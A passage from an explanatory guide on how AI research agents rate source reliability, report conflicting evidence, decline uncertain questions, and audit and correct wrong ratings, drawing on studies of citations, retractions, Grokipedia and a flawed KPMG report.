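| | Reliability 0.70 | Reliability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Support 48% | 34% | 46% |
| Support 77% | 54% | 73% |

When the figure is 34%, improving support helps more than improving sources. Perfect support would raise it to 70%, while perfect sources would raise it only to 48%. In general, raising the lower of the two by a percentage point helps more than raising the higher one. An agent that already accurately reports the pages it cites but relies on blogs should therefore improve its sources first.

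Independence here means that the agent is equally likely to misreport a reliable page and an unreliable one. Seo and colleagues' citation data roughly fit that assumption, but it could fail for a particular agent. Suppose half of an agent's citations go to long official reviews that are right 90% of the time, and the agent reports only 30% of them faithfully. The other half go to short blog posts that are right 50% of the time, and the agent reports 66% of those faithfully. Average support is still 48% and average reliability is still 70%, but only 30% of claims are both supported and true.

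The remaining 66% of claims in the original example aren't all false. Some are faithful reports of wrong pages, and others have no support but may be true anyway, because the model remembered them correctly or took them from a page it didn't cite. If a share u of the unsupported claims is true, then

share of claims that are true = support × reliability + (1 − support) × u

If citations support 48% of a report's claims, and 70% of those supported claims are true, the share of all claims that are true could be anywhere from about 34% to 86%, depending on how many of the unsupported claims are true. If half of them are, the share is about 60%.

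Better support can even make an answer less accurate. If the model's memory is right 80% of the time on some subject and its sources only 70%, raising support from 48% to 77% lowers the share of true claims from 75% to 72%. Readers can trace more of the answer to sources, but those sources are less reliable than the model's memory. So when sources contradict something an agent has good reason to believe, it should look for a better source before rewriting the claim. Checking a claim against the same bad page can also confirm an error, as the tests with planted pages showed.

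### Reporting disagreement

An answer can pass every citation check and still mislead by quoting only one side. In DeepTRACE, between 55% and 95% of the research agents' answers to debate questions had no statements in favour or no statements against.

The right way to report a disagreement between sources depends on its cause. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had annotators with linguistic training read the search results for 458 questions and sort the questions into five types, each calling for its own kind of answer.

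| Type | Example from the study | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without hedging |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
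| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest figure and perhaps mention older ones |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source |

With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode gave the right kind of answer 68.3% of the time, although its cited pages supported 96.2% of its factual sentences. It did worst on genuine disagreements, at 36.2%, where it often gave only one view or strongly favoured one. On questions without a conflict, it sometimes expressed unwarranted doubt.

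Having the model name the type of conflict before writing raised its score on genuine disagreements to 73.3%, but slightly lowered its score on questions without one. Telling it the correct type raised the overall score to 89.3%. The main difficulty was therefore recognising the type. The best model in the study did so correctly for 65.3% of the questions. The study's models date from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may recognise conflicts better. The test contains only five cases of misinformation, too few to show how well models handle it.

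Source ratings and signs of copying can help an agent choose between these types. In the supplement example, three blogs disagree with a regulator. If all three bloggers repeated one press release and none cites a trial, this is not a real conflict of research, and a neutral summary of "both sides" would give the press release far too much weight. A better answer might read: "The regulator's review of eight small trials found no clear benefit. Three blogs say the supplement works, but all three repeat the manufacturer's press release." If each blogger had analysed separate trial data, the agent should describe a real disagreement and explain what differs between the trials, such as the dose or the patients.

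### Stating a source's standing and declining to answer

A reader can judge a source better from a short description than from a score. A score such as "reliability 0.95" suggests a precision that few ratings have, and it doesn't show which subject the rating applies to. "A study found" could refer to almost anything, but "a 2019 trial of 40 people, paid for by the manufacturer" shows how the researchers know, how old the finding is and who gains from it. The agent already needs these facts for its own rating. The description should also cover the strength of the evidence, since a trustworthy regulator's review can rest on weak trials, as in the GRADE example. The agent should write "several sources" only when the sources have separate origins.

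Sometimes the best answer is that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Where to draw the line depends on the cost of being wrong. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, and declining does neither, the agent should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds

c / (1 + c)

When a wrong answer is four times as harmful, the threshold is 80%. If the three blogs are independent, the probability that the supplement doesn't work is about 60%, which is too low for a verdict. If they all repeat one press release, the probability is 89%, and the agent can answer no. For a question about a footbridge, where an error does little harm, 60% may be enough if the answer states the doubt.

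An agent that declines to answer should still report what it can, such as what it searched for, what the best source established and what is missing. It could write, "I found no trial in people over 65, so the review doesn't answer your question." It can also answer the parts of the question that have good support. Builders need to test this behaviour separately, because many tests of cited answers leave it out. Cattan and colleagues, for instance, removed the 18 questions for which the search had found nothing relevant.

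### What readers do with citations

Readers seldom check citations, but they trust answers more when they see them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Of those who saw citations, some got links relevant to the answer, and the rest got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

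Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised it no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%, and checking meant only hovering over a citation number to see the address. When they checked random citations, average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that chance could explain. Just seeing the address may therefore be enough to remove the trust gained from a random citation. But people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it, so the experiment can't show that checking lowered their trust.

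ChatGPT wrote each answer before the researchers searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant links weren't sources for the answers. The experiment took place in March 2024, and people may have become warier of chatbots since. It also measured how much people trusted the answers, not whether that trust was deserved.

If readers rarely check citations, a builder can't rely on them to catch bad ones. The Icelandic reviewers' results suggest that readers can't spot them from the quality of the writing either. The agent has to check its citations before it shows the answer, and then make that check easy for a reader to repeat. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging research agents partly by audit effort, the work it takes to verify a claim. Showing the supporting passage beside each important claim would reduce that work from searching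 a 60-page review to reading two sentences. A claim with no such passage should have a visible mark in the same place, because a reader who sees citations around it will probably assume it has one too.

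## How a wrong rating spreads and how to correct it

Citation checks can't catch a wrong reliability rating. If the regulator's review of the supplement is mistaken, an answer that reports it accurately will still pass every citation check. The wrong rating can also affect many other answers, because the agent uses it whenever a question leads to that source.

### One wrong rating, step by step

Suppose the three bloggers all repeated one press release, so they count as one source with a reliability of 0.7. If the regulator is rated 0.95, the probability that the supplement doesn't work is 89%. But if the regulator's true reliability on supplements is only 0.6, its "no" multiplies the odds that the supplement doesn't work by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, instead of 19. The blogs' factor of 2.33 in favor of "yes" outweighs that, so the probability that the supplement doesn't work falls to 39%, and the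 better answer is a weak yes.

An agent that still uses 0.95 makes the error more than once. If the review has a similarity of 0.60 to the query and the blogs have 0.75, multiplying by the ratings gives the review 0.57 and the blogs 0.53, so the review ranks first. With its true reliability, the review would score 0.36 and might not make the list. The agent applies the same rating again when it combines the sources. It then reports that a regulator found no benefit, and probably omits the 11% doubt.

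Next, a health site copies the answer. A second agent finds both the site and the original pages, rates the site 0.7 and treats it as an independent source. The agent then puts the probability of "no" at 95%, and a second copy raises that to 98%. The correct figure is still 39%, because nobody has done any new research.

If the regulator's true reliability is 0.6, an agent should expect 400 errors in 1,000 answers that rest on the regulator alone, instead of the 50 implied by the rating. The error rate is higher when the regulator and the blogs disagree, because disagreements are more common when the regulator is wrong. In 1,000 disagreements, an agent that sides with the regulator should expect about 110 errors if the rating is right and about 610 if the true reliability is 0.6.

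It is unclear how much each stage adds in real systems. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) models AI systems that do scientific research using a literature in which successes are overrepresented. It multiplies that distortion by 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated evaluation, or about 2.18 in total. These factors are rounded guesses based on related research. The model also requires every factor to be at least 1, so it can't represent a stage that corrects an error, such as an agent checking the review against the trial data.

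### Four kinds of wrong rating

When an agent overrates a source, like the regulator in this example, it repeats the source's false claims in its answers. Reviewers have a fair chance of noticing because the answers cite the source.

An underrated source is harder to notice, because its true claims never affect the answer. Suppose the regulator deserves its 0.95 after all, but a statistician who ran a trial of the supplement reports on a blog that it works. The blog also deserves 0.95. If the agent rates the blog 0.5, the report has no weight, and the probability of "no" stays at 89% when it should fall to 30%.

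The agent needs a default rating for unrated sources, and any default will be wrong for many of them. A default of 0.5 makes the agent ignore an excellent specialist site, while 0.7 gives a week-old content farm as much weight as each of the supplement blogs.

An out-of-date rating was originally right, but the source may have changed owner since then, or a journal may have retracted the paper. Like other wrong ratings, it is too high or too low, but to correct it the builder needs a more recent check rather than a better rating method.

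### Why several agents can share an error

Asking several agents helps catch these errors only if the agents don't all make the same ones. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and both answers start out equally likely. If the agents err independently and all give the same answer, the odds that it is right are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, to 1, which is a probability of 98.5%. If they all rely on the same rating list and always fail together, the probability is 80%, the same as with one agent.

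Partial sharing is also harmful. If half of each agent's errors come from the shared list and the rest are independent, three agents that agree are right 86% of the time, but ten that agree are right only 73% of the time. This is because an error in the list makes all ten wrong together, while independent errors make it rare for all ten to be right.

Real models share errors even without a common list. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures this for ten models that judged which of two answers was better. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that a group is worth is

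effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The ten judges were worth 3.51, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. At that correlation even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than five. In one example with 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers, a result looked statistically significant when every vote counted separately (z = 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96). It wasn't significant when each pair counted once (z = 1.52).

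Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. The model characteristics examined in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* explain only 34% to 62% of the variation in how often two models make the same mistake, so a builder can't reliably use them to pick two models whose errors are independent. Khan and colleagues also found that models with strong preferences among sources tend to rank those sources similarly.

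Having more agents read the same page doesn't help much either. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) starts from a simple prediction for the average of m agents' readings of one source:

variance of the average = σ² + ν²/m

Here σ² is the variance of the source's own error, and ν² is the variance of an agent's reading errors. Adding agents reduces only the part due to reading errors, so their average can never be more accurate than the source. In the experiments, even that part did not shrink as predicted, because the agents tended to misread the source in the same way.

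A reviewer may not notice the problem. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that agents reading a shared feed still accepted a rumour more than half the time when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

Different products often read different pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compares the citations of ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and Copilot in June 2026. For prompts that all four answered, two products cited no page in common in 86.7% of comparisons. A single bad page is therefore less likely to mislead all of them, though different pages can repeat the same press release. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI search engines rely on a few shared sources for obscure subjects, so the risk is higher there.

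### From Wikipedia to Grokipedia and back

Circular reporting happens when a publication repeats a claim from a source, and that source then cites the publication as independent support. In 2008 an American student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati. British newspapers repeated it, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as its source, as the *New Yorker* recounted in 2014. An agent that counted Wikipedia and the newspaper separately would have found two sources for a nickname the student made up.

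Copying can be hard to detect in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of its articles and found that 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia, but only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations went to Wikipedia or its sister sites. A program that looks for copying by comparing citations would therefore miss the connection. Some articles without the notice are also copies. One about an Indian power station opens with the same text as Wikipedia's article, including the error "Commissioned on 1996".

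Chatbots cite Grokipedia, but not often. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law counted 356,200 citations to it in AI answers during its first months, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with 24.9 million to Wikipedia. Storyboard18 reports an estimate that Grokipedia accounted for 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Neither figure shows whether chatbots treated the two encyclopedias as separate evidence, or whether the claims they took from Grokipedia were false.

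An agent should count a passage that Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia as Wikipedia's, and rate the rest of Grokipedia separately. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles.

### Retracted papers

A retraction is an unusually clear sign that a rating needs to change, and public databases list thousands of them, but models relying on memory still miss most of them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. The models had no web access, but journals had retracted all the papers well before the models' training data ended. Each model recognised between 12% and 18% of the retractions. All three missed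 the same 125 papers, compared with the 98 expected if their errors were independent.

A model's assurance that a paper hasn't been retracted is almost worthless. The three models said that about 85% of the retracted papers hadn't been retracted, and said the same of over 99.9% of the sound papers on which they gave a clear answer. They also can't reliably identify retracted papers by looking for faults, because they claimed to find "clear errors" in most of the published papers that Thelwall showed them. The agent therefore has to look up whether a paper has been retracted.

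Web access alone doesn't ensure that an AI tool will recognize a retracted paper. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. The three tools marketed specifically for research did so for none, possibly because they relied on databases that were seldom updated. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

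A low rate of citing retracted work can also be misleading. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a test with questions about 93 retracted stem-cell papers, in which ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted work and DeepSeek based only one. But ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers only because it didn't find them.

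A known error can stay on Wikipedia for years. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations to retracted papers. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. These problem citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before an editor removed them or added a visible warning. Corrections came more slowly for papers that other researchers had cited often, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source they already rate highly.

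### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer service and AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in June 2026, found that only five of the KPMG report's 45 references were accurate. Another 28 pointed to real pages but had wrong titles or other invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero judged that 12 of the 33 pages it could identify supported the report's claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 didn't. One was a 2019 railway press release cited as evidence of AI agents, though it doesn't mention AI.

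GPTZero sells a tool for finding such references, but The Decoder reports that the *Financial Times* verified the errors and that the organisations named in the report disputed its claims about them. The cause of the errors is less certain. GPTZero suspects an AI research tool, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI involvement is unconfirmed.

The report's claims then spread through coverage in trade publications and a Czech newspaper, and GPTZero found both ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 citing the report. One of these claims was that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's own survey of chief executives from the same month gives 71% for what seems to be the same question. The difference may have an innocent explanation, so the claim is doubtful but not proven false.

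A good rating for consulting firms as a class may now be out of date. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 PwC became the last of the Big Four to be caught. But GPTZero finds such material by searching for bad references, so these cases don't show what share of the firms' reports is affected. A builder would need to check a random sample before downgrading them all. Fortune (2026) reports the same problem in academic publishing, where invented references got past the reviewers of at least 53 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

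| Case | What the evidence shows | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The coati's nickname | Newspapers copied Wikipedia, which then cited a newspaper | How an AI agent would have weighed the two |
| Grokipedia | An AI-written site reuses Wikipedia's text, and chatbots cite the site | Whether agents count both as evidence and spread false claims this way |
| Retracted papers | Models miss retractions, and AI tools present retracted work without a warning | Whether other writers reuse those answers |
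| KPMG | News outlets and chatbots repeated claims from a flawed report | Whether they did so because of KPMG's reputation |

None of these cases shows an error in an agent's answer entering the training data of a later model, but this is plausible because developers train models on web text.

### Auditing the ratings

To allow an audit, the agent should log the sources it used for each claim, the rating of each source, the date of that rating and any origin the sources share. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* also recommends recording which connections an agent added itself, so that later agents don't mistake an interpretation for evidence. This proposal is untested, but without such a log a builder can't tell which answers a wrong rating affected.

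The builder can then vary each rating to see which answers change. If a formula combines the sources, this takes almost no computing. In the supplement example with one press release, the answer stays "no" as long as the regulator's reliability is above 0.70. If the blogs are independent, it has to be above 0.93. If a language model weighs the sources, the builder has to rerun it several times with each label, because its answers also vary by chance. Khan and colleagues recommend testing in conditions close to real use.

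*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) points out that comparing agents with each other can reveal how their biases differ but not a bias they all share. If one agent rates the regulator 0.95 and another 0.93, the gap is the same whether the true figure is 0.94 or 0.60. The audit therefore also needs claims whose answers come from outside the system.

Some of those claims should come from low-rated sources. A random sample of 100 claims from blogs rated 0.5 would be enough to estimate their average accuracy to within about ten percentage points. An average can hide a few excellent blogs, so the auditor should also note true and useful claims that the agent's answers missed. Adding another agent is a poor substitute for this check. *Multi-Agent Screening* shows that if k similar agents have searched a collection, and relevant items that only one of them found make up a share f of it, another such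 agent will add at most f/k of the collection on average. With four agents and a share of 8%, that is 2%. Even then, the search may be far from complete, because every agent may ignore the same good pages.

The audit should also cover each language and subject separately. Einarsson and colleagues cite evidence that models do better on the same task in English than in Icelandic. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports average correctness scores for written answers ranging from 0.31 in administrative law to 0.45 in areas such as competition and consumer law. Those tests measured models answering from memory rather than source ratings, but an average rating can hide similar differences. The correlation between relevance and correctness was only 0.08 across 11,055 answers, so an auditor can't check relevance instead of correctness.

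Checking 100 claims for every combination of ten subjects and ten languages would take 10,000 checks, so it makes sense to start with the sources that affect the most answers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured how unevenly four AI search products spread their citations among websites, on a scale from 0 (all sites cited equally) to 1 (all citations to one site). The scores ranged from 0.49 for Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT, so checking the most-cited sites first would cover a disproportionate share of the citations.

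### Keeping ratings current and repairing answers

An expiry date forces someone to recheck an old rating. Suppose, for illustration, that a source rated 0.95 has a 5% chance each year of a change, such as a new owner, that lowers its reliability to 0.6. After five years without a check, its expected reliability is 0.87, and its log-odds weight should be 1.9 instead of 2.9. The right interval between checks depends on how quickly sources of that type change.

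Events such as retractions call for an immediate check, whatever the expiry date. Shi and colleagues found that editors corrected citations faster when a Wikipedia bot had flagged the retraction. This supports automatic alerts, though it doesn't prove that the flags caused the faster corrections. A person or program still has to act on each alert, because a flag in the reference list doesn't change the claim in the text.

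Appeals can bring in information that the builder lacks. But publishers have reason to challenge only low ratings, so a system that accepts appeals only from publishers will tend to push ratings up. The system should also accept complaints from people a source has misdescribed. In the KPMG case, the companies named in the report were well placed to know that its claims about them were wrong. The builder should ask everyone who appeals for evidence about accuracy.

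Once a rating changes, the builder can use the log to find the affected answers. The agent should repeat the search as well as the calculation for each one, because the old rating also influenced which pages it read. If it only recalculated, all 1,000 answers that rest only on the regulator would keep the same verdicts, since a source with a reliability of 0.6 is still more likely to be right than wrong. The agent's confidence in them would fall from 95% to 60%, but about 400 would still be wrong. The agent should find better sources for those 1,000 questions or tell readers that the evidence is inconclusive.

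The builder should notify people whose answers have changed, but can't correct every copy of the old answers. KPMG removed its report from several websites, but that did not correct the articles that had already repeated it. The agent should therefore keep its old answers and compare new pages with them. If a page repeats one of those answers and cites nothing else, the agent should give the page no weight as evidence.
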